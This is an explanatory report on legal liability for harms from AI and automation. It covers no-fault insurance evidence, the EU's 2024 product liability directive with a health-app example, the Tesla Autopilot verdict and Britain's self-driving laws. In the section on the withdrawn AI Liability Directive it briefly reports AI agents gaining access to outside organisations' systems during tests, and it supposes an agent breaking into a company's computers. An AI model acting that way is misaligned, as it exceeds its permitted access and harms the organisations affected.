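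No-fault probably did discourage one kind of false claim. Under the traditional system, people exaggerate injuries such as whiplash to collect damages for pain and suffering, which most victims in no-fault states cannot claim. But an insurer that must pay medical bills whoever was at fault has one less reason to dispute them, which may have encouraged more treatment. Car insurance was also becoming more expensive generally, with American premiums rising about three times as fast as consumer prices for much of the 1980s (Cummins and Weiss, 1991, *The Effects of No Fault on Automobile Insurance Loss Costs*).

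### The dispute over road deaths

The economist Elisabeth Landes argued in 1982 that drivers who faced fewer lawsuits would take less care, and she found more traffic deaths in no-fault states. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund re-examined the question with more years of data and found the opposite.

Gallo made a simpler comparison. For each of the 16 no-fault states, Gallo divided the fatal accident rate in the four years before the law by the rate in the four years after it, then did the same for the 34 other states over matching periods. Rates fell by almost the same proportion in both groups. The difference was about 0.7 per cent, and Gallo concluded that no-fault had no measurable effect. But by Gallo's own calculation, the test could confirm only an effect larger than about 7 per cent. It could easily have missed a rise of 5 or 6 per cent, which across 16 states would mean hundreds of deaths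 a year.

A comparison of this kind must also account for states having chosen their own laws. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) allowed for the possibility that states adopted no-fault because their roads were already dangerous. It also adjusted for speeding, alcohol consumption, young drivers, rural roads and emergency medical services. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the study found that no-fault states had 5.5 to 9.9 per cent more deaths per mile driven than they would have had under the traditional system.

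Before the adjustments, the fatality rate in no-fault states was about 15 per cent lower than elsewhere, partly because people in the other states drank more and drove faster. The result therefore depends heavily on how accurately the researchers measured those habits.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, pointed out that most no-fault states had begun to require insurance at the same time as they restricted lawsuits, and that earlier researchers had not separated the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. To isolate the effect of restricting lawsuits, they kept only the states and years in which insurance was compulsory or no-fault applied. They then compared each state with itself over time, after removing each year's nationwide changes.

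They found about 6 per cent more road deaths under no-fault, and the effect was larger where the threshold for suing was higher. They translate this into 2,400 to 3,200 lives a year, but that figure is 6 per cent of all American road deaths. Most states never had no-fault, so the true toll would have been much smaller. When they looked only at the few years around each change in the law, which reduces the influence of other trends, the estimated increase shrank and was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the sample was smaller.

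Canadian provinces provide a further test because some restricted injury lawsuits more than any American state did. *Three Essays on Insurance* (Ghazal, 2008) compared four provinces that had adopted no-fault with three that had not. Fatal accidents rose by 6.29 per cent in Quebec and Manitoba, which had abolished lawsuits over injuries altogether, and by 4.11 per cent in Saskatchewan, where victims could still sue for losses above a certain sum. They did not change significantly in Ontario, where victims could sue over sufficiently serious injuries. Fatal accidents therefore rose more where lawsuits were more restricted, as one would expect if fear of liability makes people drive more carefully, though with only four provinces this pattern could be a coincidence.

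The studies that found no clear effect are compatible with a rise in road deaths of about 5 or 6 per cent, since an effect of that size is hard to detect in noisy data. A modest increase seems more likely than none. An increase near the top of the range that Cummins and colleagues reported is harder to believe, because drivers risk their own lives when they drive badly and because they rarely paid victims out of their own pockets under the old system.

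### Who could have prevented the accident

Most of these results fit one explanation, which is that a simple rule makes people safer when whoever controls the hazard has to pay for the harm, and less safe when it relieves them of that cost. Workers' compensation made the factory owner, who chose the machines, pay for injuries. No-fault moved the cost of a crash from the driver who caused it to the victim's insurer. Neither system based compensation on fault, so removing fault cannot by itself explain why the results differed.

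Deaths in coal mines rose even though the mine owner paid, as the factory owner did. If accidents fall when whoever controls the hazard has to pay, then the miner, not the owner, must have controlled the hazard in the mines. But if we infer control only from a fall in accidents after someone had to pay, no result could contradict this explanation. It needs separate evidence of what each party could have done, such as the layout of the mines or the price of a machine guard.

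The further support from Cohen and Dehejia is weaker than it looks. They estimate that deaths rise by 2 per cent for each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers, and attribute this to moral hazard among people who had to buy insurance. If those people had caused an average share of deaths before, the 1 per cent of drivers who became insured would have gone from causing 1 per cent of the original number of deaths to causing 3 per cent. It is hard to believe that buying insurance would triple the number of people a driver kills. Cohen and Dehejia also found no clear effect on deaths when they tested compulsory insurance laws directly.

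Cummins and colleagues suggest charging bad drivers much higher premiums, to keep no-fault's quick payments without losing the incentive to drive well. This brings back a rough inquiry into fault, because the insurer must decide whose premium to raise. But the insurer can use a speeding conviction, which is far cheaper than a trial over who caused a crash, and the victim can be paid without waiting for the insurer's decision.

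### What carries over to AI

Experience rating works only when accidents are frequent. Fishback and Kantor's figures for manufacturing in the 1910s imply roughly 130 disabling injuries a year in a factory with 1,000 workers, two of them fatal. If the owner halved that number, an insurer would notice within a year. But if one AI developer had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another had a 2 per cent chance, the first would have a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years and the second an 82 per cent chance. An insurer that looked only at past accidents would probably charge both the same premium.

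Common, limited harms such as dosing errors are closer to factory injuries. An insurer could compare overdose rates across hundreds of clinics and charge the deployer accordingly, but a new version of the model might make last year's record a poor guide. A factory owner usually controls both the machines and the people who run them, but the deployer and the developer share control of the dosing assistant, so the insurer would also have to know which company could have prevented the errors.

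Employers have a financial reason to improve safety that AI companies may not have. Ruser explains that employers usually have to pay higher wages to attract staff to a dangerous workplace, so they save money by making it safer even before anyone makes a claim. A child who receives the wrong dose has not agreed with the software company to accept that risk in return for money.

If premiums depended on accident records, AI companies would also have the same reason employers have to hide accidents, and hiding them would be easier. Everyone in a factory knows when a machine has killed someone. When a patient dies after a wrong dose, the hospital may blame the illness, and the only sign that software was involved may be a line in the deployer's logs.

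## The European Union's product liability rules for software and AI

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new European Union (EU) rules on product liability. It replaces a 1985 law and counts software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, but the victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A patient who suspects that software caused an overdose usually cannot see the deployer's logs. A court can order the company to produce them, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not.

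Each member state has to pass its own laws to put a directive into effect. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that those laws may not diverge from the directive's level of protection unless its text allows it.

The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. In the original text, the date was 9 December, but the old law covers only products that reached the market before 9 December, so neither would have covered products launched that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) closed this gap by changing the date to 8 December.

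### Who has to pay

Liability falls first on the manufacturer, and a company that sells another firm's product under its own name counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to companies that sell AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) under their own brand. In the dosing case, the company that sells the assistant to clinics is the manufacturer, although someone else trained the model. The family can also sue the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. The two are jointly and severally liable.

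If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the family may also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, a firm in the EU with a written mandate to act for it. If neither exists, the family may sue the fulfilment company, which stores, packs or dispatches the goods. A shop is liable only if the family cannot identify any of these in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. The same rule applies to an online marketplace, but only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its authority, supplied the product.

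This order of defendants suits physical goods better than software. An app that Europeans download directly from an American company doesn't pass through a warehouse and may not have an importer, so the family could have nobody in Europe to sue.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, as is a company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then sells it.

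The nurse's mistake does not reduce what the family can collect from the two companies. A court may reduce an award if the injured person was partly to blame, but not because a third party was. The directive does not apply to the clinic, which neither made nor supplied the assistant, but the family could still sue the clinic for negligence under national law.

Nuclear law names one party to pay, so victims don't have to search for the right defendant. The directive gets a similar result by making several companies each liable for the whole loss and leaving them to settle their shares afterwards. A company that builds a small firm's software into its own product can agree by contract not to seek a share from that firm. The victim can still sue the small firm directly, so it has less protection than the maker of the faulty reactor valve.

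### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. (Many American courts ask instead whether the maker could have used a safer design.) Judges must consider all the circumstances, including how people will foreseeably use the product and how any ability to keep learning after release affects it.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats misuse that is not unreasonable, such as a lapse of concentration, as foreseeable use. It also states that warnings cannot make a defective product safe, so a notice under the chat box that the AI makes mistakes would not protect the manufacturer from liability. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour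 causes harm.

This changes the problem of the 100 overdoses, where nobody could tell which were caused by the doubled figure and which by nurses' prompts. Typing pounds instead of kilograms is a foreseeable mistake. If a court decides that the public is entitled to expect a dosing assistant to check units and block extreme doses, all 100 injuries result from a defect and nobody has to sort them. A broad definition of the defect can therefore achieve much of what a causal presumption would.

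It is harder to judge whether a product is defective when it nearly always works. Every AI model gives some wrong answers, and the directive sets no error rate above which a model is defective. If an app gives one wrong answer in 100,000, a court could decide that the public is not entitled to expect anything safer. It could also decide that people are entitled never to receive certain answers, such as a recommendation to take a lethal dose. The first approach comes close to asking whether the company took reasonable care, which strict liability was supposed to make irrelevant.

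The preamble allows a court to find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of the same software version are identical, so a ruling against one could help everyone who used that version.

### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must first use the facts and evidence they have to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. This can include documents that the company has to compile for the purpose. The court can also require evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters if the raw material is a million lines of logs. It can protect trade secrets by allowing redactions or restricting who attends a hearing. The company can ask for the claimant's evidence in return.

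The directive does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit. A claimant who sues only the app's seller may therefore have to rely on national law to obtain the developer's training records, which is a practical reason to sue the developer too.

The court then applies a set of rebuttable presumptions:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
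| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

A product breaches a safety requirement if, for example, it cannot log its own operation when the law requires it to. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The presumption about typical damage relies mainly on similar cases, so it will help least with new kinds of harm.

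The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult is the one most clearly aimed at AI. The European Parliament and Council name machine learning as a technology that can make proof too hard, and mention causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining an AI system's inner workings. The claimant must argue that the difficulty exists but need not prove it. The claimant must still show that the product is probably defective or that the defect probably caused the damage.

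How much the presumption helps claimants depends on each country's standard of proof. National courts often demand a high degree of probability. Suppose a court normally requires 90 per cent certainty, and the evidence makes a defect 60 per cent likely. The claimant would ordinarily lose, but with the presumption they win unless the company produces better evidence. The presumption may add little in a court that already decides on the balance of probabilities, because the directive attaches no number to "likely".

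The presumption is also harder to apply than the vaccine table, because lawyers could argue at length about whether a difficulty is excessive. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on interpreting the presumptions.

### A wrong answer from a health app

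Suppose a patient named Maria takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. She mentions this to the AI assistant in a health app and later asks it what to take for a sore knee. The assistant recommends ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. A week later Maria is in hospital with a bleeding stomach, which costs her €50,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

The company might first object that advice is information, which the preamble says is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a dangerously wrong health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. Maria would reply that the app is software that composed an answer from what she had typed, and that the preamble lists AI systems among the software it covers. She should probably win this point, though the distinction between a program and its output is open to argument.

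Hospital records prove the damage. To prove the defect, Maria shows the court a screenshot and asks for the full conversation, the version of the model that answered, the company's tests on drug interactions and any complaints about similar answers. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the app was defective. If it complies, and the tests show that the app overlooked warfarin in 8 per cent of trials, she can probably prove the defect directly. If the tests are ambiguous, she can argue that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is likely.

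Once Maria establishes the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury, because bleeding is a typical result of taking these drugs together. She does not have to explain why the model did not account for the warfarin.

The company can now use its records to rebut the presumptions. The log might show that the app asked about other medicines and Maria said she took none, which would weaken the claim that the app was defective. It might also contain her remark that she had already taken ibuprofen daily for a month and meant to continue. The app's answer may then have changed nothing, in which case it would not be a but-for cause. Or her medical records might show an ulcer that would probably have bled anyway.

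Test results help the company less in disputing causation than in disputing the defect. Suppose it replays Maria's conversation 10,000 times and the app answers correctly 9,990 times. That is evidence about how safe the app is in general, which is relevant to whether it was defective. But the log shows that Maria received the wrong answer, and the correct answers in the replays don't change that. The replays would matter more to causation if the log were missing and the company denied that the app had ever recommended ibuprofen.

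### Does the rule reward keeping records?

Liability still depends on causation, so Maria loses if the company shows that her ulcer would have bled anyway. The directive changes who loses when the court cannot tell what caused the harm, and in many cases that is now the party that holds the evidence. Tran sees such presumptions as part of a wider move towards stricter liability for AI. In the earlier formula, they raise q, a claimant's chance of proving causation, without fixing it at one.

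A company may still be better off without logs, depending on how readily courts presume that its product caused an injury. Suppose 100 users of an app bring plausible claims of €50,000 each, and the app caused 60 of the injuries. If complete logs settle every case correctly, the company pays €3 million. Without logs, it pays €4 million if courts find for 80 claimants, but only €2 million if they find for 40.

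Logs save a company money only if, without them, courts would hold it liable for more injuries than its product caused. Out of 100 injuries, a careful company that caused 20 benefits from logs if courts would otherwise find for more than 20 claimants, while a careless company that caused 90 benefits only if they would find for more than 90. Companies that caused more of the injuries therefore have less reason to keep records voluntarily.

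The directive corrects this only in part. A company has to disclose only what it has, so one that never recorded anything has nothing to withhold. When logs are missing, the court automatically presumes a defect only if another law required them. An amendment has delayed a core part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, so that other law may not be in force yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Even so, a missing log makes it easier for the claimant to argue that proof is excessively difficult, and leaves the company with little evidence to rebut the claim.

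A company may find it easier to hide a bad test result than to explain a missing log. Failing to hand it over counts against the company only if someone suspects that the result exists, and under the preamble courts should avoid non-specific searches. The preamble also protects confidential communications with lawyers, so a company might arrange its most worrying tests through its legal department. Baird (2026), on a drug and device law blog, is instead concerned that the wider disclosure duties put such communications at risk.

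DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, complained that the burden-of-proof rules in Germany's bill went further than the directive required and would create disproportionate paperwork. Companies can't prove what their products did without some extra paperwork. The rules will probably encourage this record-keeping where courts use the presumptions freely or another law requires logs, but may discourage it elsewhere.

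The directive also helps engineers learn why rival companies' products failed, which they seldom find out. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database, which will not include settlements.

### Excluded losses, defences and updates

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. It covers only losses suffered by natural persons, so a company has no claim under it when an AI agent damages its systems.

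The directive also creates no liability for purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, though many of the most likely harms from AI agents are of these kinds. If an AI agent empties its user's bank account but injures no one, the user has to rely on other law. ActuIA reports that the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear such losses themselves.

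For the losses it covers, the directive allows no cap on what a company owes, and companies cannot exclude liability in their contracts with users. But it does not require companies to carry insurance, so a bankrupt app company could leave its victims unpaid, as Tepco might have done without government financing. If a larger developer supplied a defective model, joint and several liability lets victims claim full compensation from that developer. Member states may set up schemes to compensate victims when nobody else can pay.

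A company can escape liability by proving one of several defences, and the component maker's defence matters most for AI supply chains. In the dosing case, the developer is not liable if it can show that the assistant's defect is due to the deployer's product design, such as its lack of a working dose check. This defence brings a detailed causal dispute back into the family's lawsuit, although the deployer remains liable whatever the court decides about the developer.

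Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. An AI developer might use this defence when a model behaves in a way that no one had seen before, but courts will have to reconcile it with the preamble, under which companies should be responsible for products designed to develop unexpected behaviour. The preamble also extends the test to the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so the defence should become much weaker if researchers publish a way to detect the failure while the company can still update its model. Member states may keep existing laws that deny this defence, or deny it for particular kinds of product in the public interest.

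Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence is largely unavailable for software, because a manufacturer retains control for as long as it can supply updates. The manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective update or by the lack of an update needed for safety, although the directive does not require it to provide updates. If the user fails to install a safety update, a court may reduce or refuse compensation.

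A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts this longer period and, as Jones Day notes, may bring an older product under the new rules. Under the preamble, an AI system's continued learning can be such a modification, so courts will sometimes have to decide when a gradually changing model became a different product.

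### Which countries have passed the laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into force, and many seem likely to be late. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), in a passage updated in August 2026, lists only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted theirs. Eight other states had published bills. In September, Baird counted three states with completed laws and twelve more with drafts.

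*Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced an 8 October vote on modernising product liability law in the Bundestag, the lower house of Germany's parliament. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a statement from the governing coalition, says that the Bundestag passed the law that week. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and the government had still not sent parliament a bill by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

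Delay in passing national laws matters to victims because a directive alone does not create duties between private parties. If Maria lived in Vienna and sued before Austria had passed its law, the judge would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but might be unable to apply the new presumptions. Even states that pass their laws on time will differ on some points, such as compensation for pain and suffering, which the directive leaves to national law.

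### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that someone had failed to take due care, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that this failure led to the AI system's harmful output. The proposal could have helped people and businesses with losses that product liability excludes, as well as people suing a clinic or an employer that had used an AI system carelessly.

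The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc describes this as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela, however, told the European Parliament on 22 October 2026 that the Commission had supported the proposal, but national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already addressed some of the same issues.

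Parliament had returned to the subject because AI agents had reportedly gained access to outside organisations' systems during tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members saw gaps in the law that left the public and European businesses without full protection from such experiments.

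In the October debate, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked the Commission to bring the legislation back. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak argued that AI companies should be held responsible for harm, just as a manufacturer is when its phone charger explodes. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors while others demand more regulation. The German conservative Axel Voss, however, wants liability requirements as part of an international inspection system, so the division is not purely between left and right.

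Kokalari's first argument is a weak answer to victims. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped to negotiate the AI Act, points out that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't compensate victims either. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), it requires companies to decide who within the company manages the most serious risks. The argument about competitiveness is stronger, because lawsuits and record-keeping cost money even for a careful company that wins. But liability would also apply to American and Chinese companies whose products harm people in Europe, so European developers would not be the only ones to pay.

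Van Sparrentak's comparison with a phone charger is also weaker than it seems, because the new rules already treat the maker of an AI product that injures someone much like the maker of a charger. Van Sparrentak's call for a law that also covers development and testing is stronger. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a European company's computers while its American developer is testing it. The developer has probably not placed a product on the European market, the victim is not a natural person, and the loss may be purely financial. Any one of these would defeat a claim under the directive. The company could still sue for negligence, but it would have to prove fault and causation without the new presumptions.

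## Crashes involving automated driving: divided fault or one responsible company

The EU directive lets a victim collect the whole loss from one company and leaves the companies to settle their shares afterwards. In 2025 a jury in Miami had to divide the fault first, in a case where a Tesla that was partly driving itself had killed a woman. It assigned about two thirds of the fault to the driver and one third to the company. In Britain, the insurer of a car that drives itself pays the victim, and a law that is only partly in force will make one named company responsible for how the car drives.

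### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida. The car had Autopilot, which steers within a lane and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. On that road Autopilot would not exceed 45 miles per hour, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

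The evidence against McGee was strong. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He also accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that takes about eleven seconds to cover at his speed.

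Some of the evidence against Tesla predated the crash. Tesla warned drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways and other limited-access roads, but let them switch it on elsewhere. Autopilot shuts off after repeated signs of inattention, which is known as a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He frequently pulled over, put the car in park and then back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. On the day of the crash, the car's sensors detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car neither sounded a warning nor braked.

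Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla for selling a defective product. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the three features the plaintiffs said the car should have had. One would have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, another would have used a camera to check the driver's attention, and the third would have braked for hazards outside the car's lane.

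It is hard to say whether Autopilot was a but-for cause of the crash. One of the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that it would be speculation to claim McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. But Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* mentions an expert's view that a longer lockout after each strikeout would have prevented the crash.

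The least-cost avoider also depends on the period considered. In the last five seconds, McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash, and both sides accepted this. Over the previous three months, Tesla was probably better placed, because it had a record of every strikeout and could have lengthened the lockout for all drivers like McGee at once.

### How a third of the fault became $243 million

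Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. In this case the victims were bystanders, and in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent.

Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that the jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, or $129 million in all. Tesla owed only its own share, which a third article, *Benavides v. Tesla*, gives as $19.47 million and $23.1 million, or $42.57 million in total. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. These were against Tesla alone, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them. Tesla's total came to $242.57 million.

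McGee's share of the compensation was $86.43 million. He had settled separately with the plaintiffs, and Tesla does not have to make up any shortfall. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have pursued Tesla for that money too.

Each percentage point of fault was worth $1.29 million, but the jury's figure of 33 percent was not based on any measurement. If the crash needed both McGee's inattention and Tesla's short lockout, changing either would have prevented it, and each was a but-for cause of the entire loss. The jury's percentages are better understood as a judgement of how badly each party behaved.

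Trial judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's challenge to the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal court of appeals for the region. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

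If the court applies that limit, punitive damages will fall to $127.71 million and the total to $170.28 million. Punitive damages would then also depend on Tesla's share of fault, so each percentage point of fault assigned to Tesla would add $5.16 million to the total, four times as much as now.

This has been a slow and unpredictable way to compensate people. The victims were still waiting for a final answer seven years after the crash. Tesla had turned down a chance to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025), so even a company with expert lawyers and the car's data did not foresee the result. A jury also cannot divide fault sensibly if one party withholds evidence. Electrek reports that an independent researcher recovered crash records that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and that the judge sanctioned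 Tesla for this in October 2025.

A trial like this one can still reveal facts. Without it, the public would probably know much less about the 23 strikeouts, which engineers at other carmakers can learn from.

### Britain pays the victim first

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires an insurer to pay for deaths, injuries and most damage to other people's property if a car it insures causes an accident while driving itself. Victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective, but they must still show that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident.

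The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the carmaker or another driver. This is less drastic than channelling in nuclear law, which usually releases everyone except the operator from liability. The policy can also exclude payment to an owner who made forbidden changes to the software or skipped an update they should have known was safety-critical. The insurer would still have to pay an injured pedestrian, but it could reclaim the money from the owner.

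*Liability to Licensing* (2026), an overview by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, confirms that the 2018 Act is already in force. The Act covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves safely, and it had recognised none by the time Parliament passed a second law, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

The 2024 Act sets out who is responsible for the driving. A company applies to have a type of vehicle authorised, and must show that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The authorisation names an "authorised self-driving entity", most likely the carmaker or the software developer, which must keep the vehicle up to that standard for as long as people use it. If the cars start running red lights, the regulator can demand information from this company, fine it, or suspend the authorisation. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold safety information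 or give false information about safety, and senior managers can be liable too.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person commits no offence through the way it drives, such as speeding. They lose this protection if the car signals them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed, or if they deliberately interfere with its equipment so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to. For other purposes they still count as the driver, so they must be insured and fit to drive.

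Naming a company in this way does not make it liable to victims. The insurer pays them, and the named company bears the cost only if the insurer recovers it or raises premiums for that model. Premiums could be an effective incentive because an insurer that covers thousands of identical cars will soon notice if they crash too often, as insurers did with large factories.

Most of the 2024 Act takes effect only when ministers set a date, and they have been bringing it in piecemeal:

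| Provision | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 55 and 56 | Extend offences such as tampering with a vehicle to software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Most of Part 5 | Permits for automated passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Section 78 | Restricts marketing terms to authorised vehicles | Restrictions apply from 7 January 2027 |
| Part 1 | Authorises vehicles and names the responsible company | Main provisions not in force |
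| Sections 46 to 49 | Protect the user-in-charge from prosecution | Not in force |

Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records the January changes, and its *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records the May changes. The date for the marketing rules comes from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. In June 2025 the government said it expected to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. The safety principles that will guide authorisation were still in draft in September 2026, when ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* supported them as a sound foundation. So nobody yet knows whether the British method makes roads safer.

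### The same crash under British law

A 2019 Model S would not qualify as a self-driving car in Britain, because Autopilot requires the driver to watch the road. The law would therefore treat McGee as an ordinary driver. Prosecutors could charge him, and his motor insurer would pay the victims in full, since motor policies there must cover injuries to other people without an upper limit. Tesla would be involved only if the insurer or the victims sued it.

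The British rules therefore make the person at the wheel responsible for the driving, however much the car does by itself, unless the car is authorised, in which case someone else is responsible. This is easy to apply as long as drivers know which kind of car they have. McGee seems to have had a mixed understanding of his. He testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, but also that he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

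Tesla's advertising may not have helped drivers in general. A company video from before McGee bought the car included the line "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons," though there is no evidence that McGee saw it. The marketing restrictions are meant to address this problem. Without them, a simple division between two kinds of car would be much less fair.

Suppose McGee's car had been authorised and the whole 2024 Act had been in force. The family would claim from the car's insurer, which would pay once they showed that the car was driving itself when it hit the Tahoe. Prosecutors could not charge McGee for running the stop sign unless the car had told him to take over and he had not done so in time. The regulator would examine the authorised entity, and the insurer would decide whether to sue the manufacturer.

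But McGee was pressing the accelerator. If that means he was controlling the car, it was not driving itself, and neither the insurer's special duty nor his protection from prosecution applies. In the Florida case the two sides disagreed about which Autopilot features remained active after he pressed the pedal. British courts would face similar disputes. These would at least be easier to settle than Tesla's share of the fault, which the Miami jury put at 33 per cent, because a good log can show who was in control at a particular moment but not how to divide fault.

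### How well people divide fault

A verdict doesn't show how much jurors blamed the machine itself, because a machine cannot be a defendant. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people in the United States, acting as jurors, could at first assign blame to an AI system and then could not. The four invented cases concerned a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted business data. None involved driving.

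Each participant judged two of the cases in three phases:

1. They divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned some of the rules that turn fault into money, and divided it once more while a calculator showed who would pay what.

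Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. Three participants divided the fault over the manuscript identically, giving 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. They then had to decide what to do with the AI's 15 per cent. The last column shows what the deployer would pay on a loss of $100,000 if each party owed only its own share.

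| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 |

P167 gave the whole 15 per cent to the deployer. P099 scaled the other three parties' shares up to total 100 per cent, keeping their proportions the same. P033 more than doubled the victim's share and cut the deployer's from 40 to 30 per cent, although there was more fault to divide among the remaining parties.

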